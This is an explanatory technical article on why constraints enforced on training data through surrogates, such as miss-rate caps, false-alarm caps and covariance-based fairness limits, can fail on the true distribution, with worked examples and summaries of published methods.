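# Proxy constraints in constrained learning: why a constraint met on training data can fail on the true distribution

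## What a proxy constraint is and how the gap arises

Constrained learning trains a model to minimise one measure of error while keeping other measures within stated limits. A hospital might want a screening model that is as accurate as possible overall but misses at most 10% of the patients who have the disease. A bank might want an accurate credit model whose approval rates for men and women are within five points of each other. Both requirements concern counts of decisions about future patients or applicants. Training uses a finite sample of past cases in place of the future population and, because its standard algorithms need smooth functions, a smooth function in place of the count. A proxy constraint is any constraint that training enforces in place of the intended one, and a model can satisfy the proxy while violating the intended constraint.

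Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, ask whether a classifier trained to 80% parity between groups will still reach 80% in use. Their answer is "not quite", and they expect small violations on new data even when it comes from the same source as the training data. The size of the violations depends on the sample, the range of models that training can choose from, and the smooth function used as a proxy for the constraint. Errors from these sources can cancel as well as add up.

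### The problem as stated and as sampled

In the notation of that paper, the task is to choose model parameters θ that

minimise E[ℓ₀(x; θ)] subject to E[ℓᵢ(x; θ)] ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

E is the average over the distribution that cases x come from, ℓ₀ is the loss for overall performance, and each ℓᵢ scores one requirement. Subtracting the limit from the score makes the right-hand side of the constraint zero. In the hospital example, the score is 1 for each ill patient the model misses and 0 for each one it finds. The average of this score minus 0.10 over the ill patients is at most zero exactly when the miss rate is at most 10%.

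Each of these inequalities is a population constraint, which nobody can evaluate because the true distribution is unknown. Training therefore replaces the expectation with an average over a finite sample and enforces an empirical constraint. A model is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, and it can be feasible on the sample but not in the population. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give each requirement its own distribution and sample. This is closer to practice than a single pooled data set, because a miss rate is calculated only from people who are ill, and a group's approval rate only from members of that group. A hospital with 100,000 records may have only a few hundred that are relevant to a given constraint.

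The constraints described so far limit averages, so a limit on harm can be met even if one patient in a hundred suffers badly, as long as the other 99 suffer nothing. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, therefore also treat pointwise constraints, which must hold for every input apart from a set of probability zero. In their example, a model's predictions should not depend on gender, and a pointwise constraint limits how much each person's prediction changes when the recorded gender changes, rather than the average change across everyone. When only a sample is available, their definition of success lets even a pointwise constraint fail on a small share of the population.

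### Counts and their smooth substitutes

The hospital's and the bank's limits are both rate constraints, which limit the share of cases that receive a given prediction. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) define them as limits on a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of the shares that a model classifies as positive and as negative on chosen subsets of the data. Recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds (one minus the miss rate), fits this form. Churn, the share of decisions that flip when a new model replaces an old one, also fits, as do many fairness goals.

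Gradient-based training adjusts parameters in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a rate gives it no direction to follow. The model scores each case and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, so a tiny change in the parameters usually moves every score slightly and flips no prediction. The rate stays constant until a score crosses zero, then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

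A surrogate is a smooth or nearly smooth function that training optimises in place of the count. For a miss rate, the count adds 1 for each ill patient whose score s is below zero. For every ill patient, the hinge adds max(0, 1 − s) and the sigmoid adds 1/(1 + eˢ).

| Score of an ill patient | Count of misses | Hinge | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| +0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
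| −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| −2.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.88 |

The hinge never falls below the count, and it grows without limit as a miss becomes more confident. The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, but it can overcount or undercount. A narrow miss adds only slightly more than 0.5 when it should add 1, and a patient the model correctly identifies adds more than 0 when they should add nothing.

In ordinary training, minimizing the hinge loss instead of the error count leads to the right classifier as data accumulate. *SLIDE* (2022) examines whether this property carries over when the hinge is used in a constraint, and finds that meeting existing surrogate constraints does not guarantee meeting the original one. This is because a constraint depends on the surrogate's actual value, while a training loss only has to rank models in roughly the right order.

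Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, give a condition under which a bounded surrogate closely approximates the true difference between two groups' selection rates on the sample. If every surrogate output lies within γ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate difference is at most ε, their theorem limits the true difference to ε + γ. This bound is slightly too small. If every output is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, then γ is 0.1, the surrogate difference is 0.8 and the true difference is 1, but the theorem allows only 0.9. Working through the worst case gives a bound of (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is almost the same when γ is small. Their practical advice therefore still holds: multiply scores by a constant above 1 before applying the sigmoid, which pushes outputs towards 0 and 1. Their experiments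 showed no sign that the steeper curve made training harder.

### The Lagrangian as a game

To enforce constraints during training, most methods use the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a weight:

L(θ, λ) = E[ℓ₀(x; θ)] + λ₁E[ℓ₁(x; θ)] + … + λₘE[ℓₘ(x; θ)], with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights are Lagrange multipliers. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes the procedure as a game in which one player picks θ to minimize L and an opponent picks λ to maximize it. While the model violates a constraint, the opponent raises that constraint's multiplier, which increases the first player's penalty for the violation. In code, the opponent's update takes one line, which adds a small step size times the current violation to the multiplier and keeps the result from going below zero. When the constraint holds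 with slack, the multiplier falls and training returns to the objective. A pointwise constraint needs a separate multiplier for every training example, while an average constraint needs only one in total.

A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue against this with a small example. Minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies strictly between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. With a fixed weight below 1 on sin x, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is violated. With a weight above 1, the minimum moves to 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary. No fixed weight gives the right answer, but adaptive multipliers with enough damping find it. Adaptive multipliers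 have difficulties when the problem is not convex, as with neural networks. Updates to the model and the multipliers may cycle without converging, so some methods return a random mixture of several models. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that a constraint met on the training data need not hold on new data.

The gap depends most on which quantity is used to update the multipliers. If the Lagrangian contains a sigmoid, the multiplier stops rising once the sigmoid average reaches the limit, whatever the count is. In the two-player method of Cotter and colleagues, the true count is used to update the multipliers, and only the player that sets θ uses the surrogate. The term "proxy constraint" originally referred only to this kind of setup. A large final multiplier means that loosening the limit would improve the objective a lot, and *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) identifies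 this sensitivity as the main difference between generalisation bounds with constraints and without them.

### An identity for the gap

Three numbers describe how a trained model stands on one constraint: the surrogate's average on the sample, the true constraint's value on the same sample, and the true constraint's value in the population. Adding and subtracting the sample values gives

population value = surrogate on the sample
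 + (true constraint on the sample − surrogate on the sample)
 + (population value − true constraint on the sample).

This holds for any model and any data. The upper bracket is the surrogate mismatch and the lower one is the constraint generalisation error. A positive bracket means that the constraint value is worse than the number before the bracket. Training on a surrogate directly lowers only the surrogate's sample value.

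Researchers have mostly studied the bracketed terms separately. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) study the mismatch between the count and the surrogate when the constraint limits the difference between two groups' selection rates. They call this mismatch the "surrogate-fairness gap" and calculate it as the average of the count minus the surrogate in one group, minus the same average in the other. If the surrogate is unbounded, a few cases far from the decision boundary can dominate this gap. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the generalisation error, which they define as the average amount by which the difference between groups on fresh samples exceeds the difference on the training sample.

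Two further terms separate the population value from the intended constraint, and more data of the same kind shrinks neither. The model may serve a population other than the one that supplied the sample, which adds (value in the population of use − value in the sampled population). The data may also record something other than the intended quantity, which adds (value of the intended quantity − value of the recorded quantity), both measured in the population of use. Cotter and colleagues describe an online shop that has many examples of customers who clicked an advertisement and visited, but few of customers who clicked and bought. A recall constraint on visits could hold in every sample while recall on purchases was poor.

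### A miss rate capped at 10%

In a made-up example of the hospital's limit, two models, one trained with the hinge and the other with the sigmoid, each reach a surrogate value of exactly 0.10 on a sample of 100 ill patients. Both models' miss rates are 0.03 higher in the population than on the sample.

| | Hinge | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate on the sample | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Surrogate mismatch | −0.06 | +0.03 |
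| True miss rate on the sample | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Constraint generalisation error | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Miss rate in the population | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Ordinary score patterns produce both columns. Suppose that, of 100 ill patients, the hinge model misses four with scores of −0.5, which add 1.5 each, finds eight with scores of +0.5, which add 0.5 each, and scores the other 88 at 1 or more, where the hinge is zero. The total is 10, or 0.10 per patient. Suppose the sigmoid model narrowly misses 13 patients at −0.08, which add 0.52 each, and finds the other 87 at +3.26, which add about 0.037 each. That total is also about 10. The training log shows the constraint as equally satisfied in both cases, yet the hinge model is safe and the sigmoid model misses 16% of the ill.

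The hinge model is safe because its surrogate can only overstate the miss rate, so the mismatch is never positive. The model therefore stays within the limit on the true distribution as long as the sampling error is no larger than the size of the mismatch plus any room left under the limit. The drawback is that the model missed only four patients in the sample when the limit allowed ten, and it probably raised more false alarms to do so. The protection also depended on how the scores happened to fall. With a sampling error of 0.07, the hinge model would have failed too.

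### Bounding a difference of rates

Upper bounds on two rates do not give an upper bound on their difference, because the second bound is subtracted. Suppose a constraint limits group A's selection rate minus group B's, and training replaces each rate with its hinge bound, the group's average of max(0, 1 + s), where s is a person's score and the model selects people with positive scores. Half of group A scores +0.4 and the rest −1. In group B, 30% score +0.4 and 70% score −0.6. Each rejected person in group B still adds 0.4 to the hinge sum, while those in group A add nothing, so both averages are 0.70. The surrogate difference is therefore zero, although the model selects 50% of A and 30% of B.

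A valid upper bound on a difference needs an upper bound on each added term and a lower bound on each subtracted term. Defining a rate constraint as a sum with non-negative weights does this automatically, because "minus B's selection rate" must be written as "plus B's rejection rate, minus one". The hinge for B's rejections averages 1.30, so the bound on the difference becomes 0.70 + 1.30 − 1 = 1.00.

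This bound is valid but useless, since no difference of rates can exceed 1. The same problem arises for any model when the limit applies in both directions, A minus B and B minus A. For any score s, max(0, 1 + s) and max(0, 1 − s) add up to at least 2, so the two hinge bounds also add up to at least 2, and at least one of them is 1 or more. No model can satisfy a two-sided limit below 1 if the limit is built from ordinary hinges of equal scale. Limiting differences between groups therefore requires giving up the guarantee of an upper bound, using a tighter surrogate, or using the true count in part of the procedure.

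### Choosing the model on the same sample

If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, the generalisation error is only sampling noise. With 200 positives and a true recall of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The sample recall will usually be within about four percentage points of the true recall, and it is roughly as likely to be too high as too low.

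Training searches many models and keeps one that looks feasible on the sample, but some models look feasible only because of noise. Suppose the constraint allows a miss rate of at most 10%, and a model's true miss rate is 15%. On a sample of 200 positives, that model meets the constraint just under 3% of the time. Among 100 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is above 90%. Real candidates resemble one another, so they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent models. However, loosening a constraint usually improves the objective, so training settles at the constraint's limit, where there is no room for error, and favours models whose sample violations understate the real ones.

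The standard way to bound the gap between the sample rate and the population rate is uniform convergence, which covers every model in a class at once, including whichever one training picks. For a finite class of K models and a sample of N cases, the two rates differ by at most √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)) for all K models simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 200 positives and δ at 5%, this bound is 0.096 for one model, 0.144 for a hundred and 0.209 for a million. Most classes are infinite, so the bound uses the VC dimension d instead of K. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Chamon and colleagues use the bound √((1/N)[1 + ln(4(2N)ᵈ/δ)]) for losses between 0 and 1. A linear classifier on ten features has d = 11, which gives a bound of 0.60 with 200 positives, too loose to be useful for a constraint limit of 0.10. With 100,000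 positives the bound falls to 0.037. These are worst-case figures and the actual gap is usually far smaller, but for a large neural network the bounds are almost uninformative.

Restricting the class tightens the bound but can make the multiplier method less accurate, because the method comes closest to exact on rich classes. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) is a recent attempt to achieve both a tight bound and accurate optimisation.

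Laakom and colleagues measured this error in neural networks trained on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared ordinary training with three techniques that penalise unfairness. All four showed a larger gap between groups on test data than in training, most clearly when data were scarce. Some of the fairness techniques increased this generalisation error, in certain cases to twice that of ordinary training. This would be expected if part of the fairness achieved in training came from fitting noise.

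Sampling error is largest for small groups. If only 20 of the 200 positives belong to a minority, the standard error of that group's recall is 6.7 points. When two groups are compared, most of the error in the difference comes from the smaller one. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) expresses this effect as a factor 1/p₀ + 1/p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the population. The factor is 4 for two equal groups and about 21 for a split of 95 to 5.

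The number of constraints can also grow quickly. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) counts one for each pair of group and class under demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of group. Four groups and ten classes therefore give 40 constraints. Equalised odds, which also conditions on the true class, gives 400. If each of 20 constraints had an independent 5% chance of failing in the population, all 20 would hold only 36% of the time. In theory, a bound that covers every constraint at once need not be much wider, because it depends on their number only through a logarithm. Moving from one constraint to 40 widens the single-model bound above from 0.096 to 0.136. But that calculation assumes 200 cases for each constraint. With 2,000 positives, the standard error for one overall recall constraint is 0.7 percentage points. Dividing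 those positives evenly among 40 subgroups leaves 50 cases in each and raises the standard error to 4.2 points.

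## A cap on false alarms set from a finite sample

Sampling error is easiest to study in a classifier that already has its scores and needs only a threshold above which to flag cases. Counting the sample errors at each threshold is quick, so the method needs no smooth surrogate and the surrogate mismatch is zero. The whole gap between the false-alarm rate on the sample and the rate in the population is therefore constraint generalisation error.

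Neyman–Pearson classification looks for the classifier that misses the fewest positive cases while keeping the false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it flags, at or below a limit α. The name comes from a theory of hypothesis testing that assumes the distributions of both classes are known. In *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, Scott and Nowak (2005) built on 2002 work by Cannon and colleagues to develop a version that learns from examples. In their tumour example, α limits the share of healthy patients who go through needless treatment or further tests.

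The usual alternative to capping false alarms is to weight each kind of error and minimise the weighted total. Scott and Nowak point out that it is hard to say how much worse a missed malignant tumour is than a false alarm, whereas the operator of a network intrusion detector knows how many alerts the staff can examine. Minimising the weighted total also requires the right class proportions, and cancer is far more common among the cases at a cancer research institute than in the general population. The false-positive rate depends only on negative cases, so a change in the proportions does not affect it.

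Any guarantee about a classifier learned from a sample can hold only with high probability, because an unlucky sample can produce an arbitrarily bad classifier. Scott and Nowak's rule keeps the false alarm rate on the sample below α plus a tolerance that shrinks as the number of negative examples grows. With high probability, the false alarm rate on the true distribution then exceeds α by at most a small amount. This guarantee is weaker than a cap, so it would not satisfy a hospital with a strict limit of 5%.

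### Why the obvious threshold fails half the time

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold whose sample false-positive rate is at most α. Scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for negative cases and 2 for positive cases. They set α at 5% and chose a threshold for each of 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases. Only about half of the thresholds kept the population false-positive rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

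With 500 negatives, a 5% limit allows 25 false alarms in the sample. The population rate exceeds 5% whenever the threshold falls below the true 95th percentile of negative scores. On average, 25 of the 500 scores lie above that percentile, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The threshold is too low if 25 or fewer scores lie above the percentile, which happens 55% of the time. More data makes the typical violation smaller but only slightly less frequent, because the probability of a violation approaches one half.

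### A threshold with a known failure rate

Tong and colleagues raise the threshold by a margin that they calculate exactly, using the ranks of the scores (their order statistics):

1. Split the negatives in half at random, and train the score on one half together with all the positives.
2. Score the n held-out negatives and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Each score is a candidate threshold.
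3. For each rank k, calculate the probability v(k) that the k-th smallest score breaks the cap.
4. Use the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the failure rate that the user will tolerate.

The probability in step 3 is

v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. With α at 5%, the k-th smallest score breaks the cap exactly when it lies below the true 95th percentile, which means that at least k of the n scores lie below it. Each score does so independently with probability 0.95, and v(k) is the binomial probability of k or more such scores. The argument works for any distribution and for any score, good or bad. If scores can tie, v(k) is an upper bound instead of the exact probability. The chosen rank depends only on n, α and δ, so nobody picks it by looking at the scores.

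For 500 held-out negatives and δ at 5%, v(483) is 5.6% and v(484) is 3.4%. The rule therefore picks rank 484, which leaves 16 false alarms in the sample, a rate of 3.2%. That is 1.8 percentage points below the cap. The uniform-convergence VC bound from the previous section would require a margin of almost 16 points, three times the cap.

The safest available threshold is the highest held-out score. It fails when all n scores lie below the true 95th percentile, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability is 0.0510 for n = 58 and 0.0485 for n = 59, so a 5% cap with 5% tolerance needs at least 59 held-out negatives, or 118 before the split. A 1% cap with the same tolerance needs 299. Raising the cap from 5% to 10% reduces the minimum to 29, and raising only the tolerance to 10% reduces it to 45 (Tong and colleagues swap these last two figures). The minimum applies only to the held-out negatives.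 *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the size of the training portion affects the quality of the score, and therefore the miss rate, but not the control of false positives.

The minimum sample size matters most when the capped class is rare. Tong and colleagues analysed 6,365 observations from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities. Only 60 preceded the onset of a state-led mass killing. The error to cap was failing to predict a killing, so these 60 observations filled the role that negatives have in a false-alarm cap. Holding out half of them leaves 30, and the tightest cap these can support is 7.4%, with a 10% tolerance for exceeding it.

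### The price in missed positives

A higher threshold misses more positives. For the two normal distributions in the simulation, with α and δ both at 5%, the increase in missed positives is as follows.

| Held-out negatives | False alarms allowed in the sample | Average false-positive rate in the population | Positives missed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 55% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 52% |
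| 500 | 16 | 3.4% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 224 | 4.5% | 38% |
| Distribution known | – | 5.0% | 36% |

The guarantee lowers recall by 19 points with 59 negatives and by about two with 5,000. Part of this loss comes from relying on a single split of the data. Tong and colleagues therefore repeated the split up to 15 times and took a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. In simulations with six learning algorithms, single-split classifiers exceeded the 5% cap in 2.0% to 3.6% of data sets. Voting over 15 splits lowered this to 0.5% or less, with slightly fewer misses on average, but the proof covers only the single split.

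They also tested the method on gene-expression data from 498 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. They set a 10% cap on the share of high-risk patients labelled as low-risk, with a tolerance also of 10%. Meeting this cap meant labelling more low-risk patients as high-risk. Over repeated random splits into training and test patients, they compared the order-statistic threshold with one that put the capped error rate at 10% on the training data.

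| Learning algorithm | Cap broken, training-data threshold | Cap broken, order-statistic threshold | Low-risk patients mislabelled, training-data threshold | Low-risk patients mislabelled, order-statistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 94% | 7% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | 100% | 11% | 0.3% | 12.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 57% | 4% | 18.3% | 76.3% |

The training-data threshold failed much more than half the time for two of the three algorithms. The one-half rate applies to a score fixed in advance, but these scores were learned from the same patients used to set the threshold. A random forest fits its training cases so closely that the threshold was far off for new ones, and the forest mislabelled 53% of high-risk test patients on average. The 11% for the order-statistic threshold is slightly above the tolerance, but each test set held only about 44 high-risk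 patients, so the measured rates are noisy. Naive Bayes met the cap but mislabelled three-quarters of the low-risk patients, which would make it useless in a clinic.

### Capping both errors

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, control both error rates by letting the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided. They use two thresholds, leave the cases between them undecided, and measure each error rate only among the decided cases. Their procedure checks every pair of thresholds on held-out data and keeps those with few enough errors in both classes. The limit on errors accounts for the search over pairs, so the guarantee still holds when they pick the pair that decides the most cases. If no pair passes, every case stays undecided, much as the safety test in the later case on student grades can end without returning a model.

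Rava and Gang simulated two normal classes, with 500 held-out cases per class and a 10% cap on each error rate. A rival method that set both sample error rates at the cap broke at least one cap in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, depending on how far apart the classes were. If each cap failed independently half the time, at least one would fail in 75% of runs. Rava and Gang's method broke a cap in at most 0.50% of runs, well below its 5% tolerance. When the class means were two standard deviations apart, it left 42.2% of cases undecided, compared with 19.4% for a rule based on the true distributions. At three standard deviations, the figures were 1.7% and zero.

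### Tightening any constraint by a margin

The order-statistic rule needs a single score and a threshold. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, extend the idea to models with many parameters and to any constraint of the form E[ℓ(x; θ)] ≤ 0. They prove that the failure rate of one half also holds in this setting under standard assumptions. As the sample grows, a model trained with the plain empirical constraint satisfies the population constraint with probability approaching one half.

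The simplest repair is to add a fixed margin to the sample average, large enough to cover every model in the class. Such a margin is wasteful for models whose constraint scores vary little from case to case. A margin that adapts to the model gives

average of ℓ(x; θ) on the sample + z σ̂(θ)/√n ≤ 0,

where σ̂(θ) is the estimated standard deviation of the constraint score across cases and z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence, 1.645 for 95%. The added term is z standard errors of the sample average. If a model's constraint score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin is 3.7 percentage points with 500 cases and 1.2 with 5,000.

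This version is awkward to optimise because the standard-deviation term can make a convex constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold under every small reweighting of the sample. They measure its size by the χ²-divergence, the average squared change in the weights relative to equal weights, and allow up to z²/n. The worst reweighting shifts weight towards the cases with the highest constraint scores and can raise the average score by about z σ̂(θ)/√n, so the constraint accounts for the variance without a separate estimate. Training then follows the ordinary Lagrangian method.

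In large samples, the trained model's constraint value in the population is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of σ/√n and a mean z standard deviations below zero. It therefore exceeds zero with probability δ, and when z is zero, this probability is the failure rate of one half. The guarantee is exact in the limit, so the method gives up no more accuracy than the chosen confidence requires. With several constraints, the probability that all of them hold also depends on their correlations.

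Xue and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint capped the difference between men's and women's selection rates, with caps from 0.01 to 0.05. They treated the full data set as the population, drew 100 training samples from it, and trained a logistic regression on each. The plain empirical constraint held in the population about half the time. With target probabilities of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, the calibrated constraint held about as often as intended. Going from the plain constraint to the 95% target raised the classification error by about 2%.

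The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment. It assumes a unique best model, a constraint that binds and twice-differentiable constraint functions, but a selection rate is a count, so it changes in jumps. Xue and colleagues handled the count as the two-player method of Cotter and colleagues does, using a sigmoid as the surrogate.

### What the guarantees assume

Calibration needs large samples because it relies on a normal approximation. With a 5% false-positive cap and 59 held-out negatives, the margin for 95% confidence permits one false alarm, and the resulting threshold exceeds the cap 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This failure rate is about 9% with 500 negatives and just over 5% with 5,000. The order-statistic rule keeps the failure rate at or below 5% at all these sizes because it uses the exact binomial probability.

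Both methods assume that the cases are independent. If 60 held-out scans came from 20 patients, and each patient's three scans received nearly identical scores, a threshold set at the highest score would exceed the false-alarm cap with probability close to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The negatives encountered in use must also follow the same distribution as those in the sample. In the normal example, 500 negatives give a threshold with a false-positive rate of about 3.4%. If healthy patients at another hospital score half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold flags 9.2% of them. With 5,000 negatives from the original hospital, the rate at the other hospital would rise to 11.6%, because the margin shrinks as the sample grows.

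Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, cover the case where there are many examples from the old population and a few from the new one. Their procedure finds the tightest cap on the old data that still allows a classifier with a low miss rate and an acceptable false-positive rate on the new examples. It then uses positives from the old data to reduce misses further. If the old data are uninformative, the result is about as good as using the new examples alone. The guarantee is again a cap plus a tolerance of order 1/√n, where n is the number of negatives from the new population.

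Wrong labels are a different problem because some of the held-out "negatives" may be positives. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) estimates the probability that each case is truly negative and weights the case accordingly. In the two-class version, the threshold sets the weighted false-positive rate exactly at α. Because this leaves no margin below the cap, the method relies on large samples and accurate estimates of those probabilities.

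## Covariance in place of equal selection rates

In the false-alarm case, the gap came entirely from sampling error. A popular constraint on selection rates can fail even on the training data.

Demographic parity requires a classifier to select the same share of each group, such as 30% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. The usual measure of a violation is the difference between the two selection rates. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) recommend parity when the training labels come from past decisions that were biased against a group. They think parity can mislead when the labels are reliable, because a difference in rates may have a legitimate explanation.

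They wanted to limit the disparity between selection rates without using group membership when making decisions. Because selection rates are non-convex and have no useful gradient, Zafar and colleagues limited the covariance between group membership and the classifier's score instead:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ) ≤ c.

Here zᵢ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, z̄ is A's share of the sample, and f(xᵢ) is the score. The classifier selects people with positive scores. For a linear classifier, this constraint is linear in the parameters, so training remains a convex problem that standard solvers handle well.

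### From selection rates to average scores

The covariance constraint follows from demographic parity in one step. The difference in selection rates on the sample is

average over A of 1[f(x) > 0] − average over B of 1[f(x) > 0],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing this indicator with the raw score f(x) gives the difference between the groups' average scores. In the covariance sum, each member of A has weight N_B/N and each member of B has weight −N_A/N, where N_A and N_B are the group sizes. Therefore

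covariance = (N_A N_B / N²) × (average score in A − average score in B).

The multiplying factor is 0.25 for two equal groups and 0.0475 for a split of 95 to 5, so the same limit c allows a difference in average scores about five times as large in the second case. The effect of the limit also depends on the scale of the scores, because halving every score halves the covariance but changes no decision. Khatti and colleagues, who prove the same identity, note that it is hard to work out which covariance limit corresponds to a desired limit on selection rates.

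### Eight people with zero covariance

Suppose the four members of group A have scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the four members of group B have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero and satisfies even the strictest limit. But the classifier selects people with positive scores, who make up 25% of A and 75% of B. The surrogate mismatch accounts for all 50 percentage points of this difference, and collecting more data of the same kind would not reduce it. The difference can be even greater in larger groups. With 100 people in each group, a single score of 99 can balance 99 scores of −1, so the covariance can be zero even when the selection rates are 1% and 99%.

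The constraint can also reject a classifier that satisfies parity. If A's scores are 3 and −1 and B's are 1 and −1, the classifier selects half of each group, but the average scores are 1 and 0. Copying these four people any number of times leaves the selection rates equal and the covariance unchanged, which contradicts Zafar and colleagues' statement that equal selection rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large enough sample. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, constructed data sets with both kinds of error. One has a surrogate difference of zero and a true difference of 25 points, and the other has a true difference of zero and a surrogate difference of 0.5.

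### Why the intercept has no effect

The intercept of a classifier is a constant b that it adds to every score. Raising b selects more people, so the intercept has a large influence on selection rates. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, prove that it has no influence on the covariance. If f(x) = g(x) + b, the covariance is

(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) g(xᵢ) + (b/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄).

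The second sum is zero because deviations from an average add to zero. Adding different constants to the eight scores shows the effect.

| Added to every score | Selected in A | Selected in B | Difference, A minus B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25% | 0% | +25 points | 0 |
| 0 | 25% | 75% | −50 points | 0 |
| +2 | 100% | 75% | +25 points | 0 |
| +4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Training chooses among these intercepts based only on accuracy. The proof also covers a similar linear constraint by Donini and colleagues, who give a condition under which their constraint limits the true difference. Lohaus and colleagues object that this condition is non-convex, so Donini and colleagues check it only after training, when one can directly count the people selected in each group.

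### Flexible models need to change only a few scores

Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult income data, using an RBF kernel, which lets the decision boundary bend around individual cases. They varied the limit on the linear fairness constraint and the strength of a penalty on model complexity. Tightening the limit reduced the difference in selection rates only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the model simple, and had no effect when the penalty was weak.

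Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing a few scores. If the average score in a group of 500 has to rise by 0.1, the model can add 50 to the score of one person it already selects, without changing any decisions.

A larger comparison used training data on 10,000 people from Adult and a limit of zero. With the RBF kernel, the covariance constraint reduced the difference in average scores on test data from 0.52 to 0.02, but the difference in selection rates only fell from 0.21 to 0.20. A simpler model, a linear classifier, also failed on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with descriptive labels. Its difference in average scores fell from 0.51 to 0.02, while its difference in selection rates fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The CelebA test set contained more than 190,000 images, so sampling noise was negligible.

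In practice, classifiers often give a few people extreme scores. Yao and colleagues examined logistic classifiers on three data sets and counted the people who were unusually far from the decision boundary. These people made up 7.61% of the test cases in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in a bank marketing data set. The classifiers selected almost all of them.

Part of the failure in the comparison by Lohaus and colleagues came from choosing the kernel width and complexity penalty for accuracy alone. When they instead chose the fairest settings among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the RBF models with linear constraints became much fairer, though the linear models on CelebA still failed. But this procedure makes it unclear whether the fairness comes from the constraint or from the choice of settings.

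### Closer substitutes for the count

Other substitutes for the indicator follow the count more closely. The table applies several of them to the same eight people.

| Quantity averaged for score s | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if s > 0, otherwise 0 (the count) | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(0, s) | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Sigmoid of s | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.12 |
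| tanh(max(0, s)) | 0.25 | 0.57 | −0.32 |
| Sigmoid of 10s | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

Zafar and colleagues proposed min(0, s), known as the convex-concave relaxation, in a second paper. On the two-dimensional toy data that Lohaus and colleagues used, it follows the true difference more closely than the raw score but is still far from it. It also makes training non-convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

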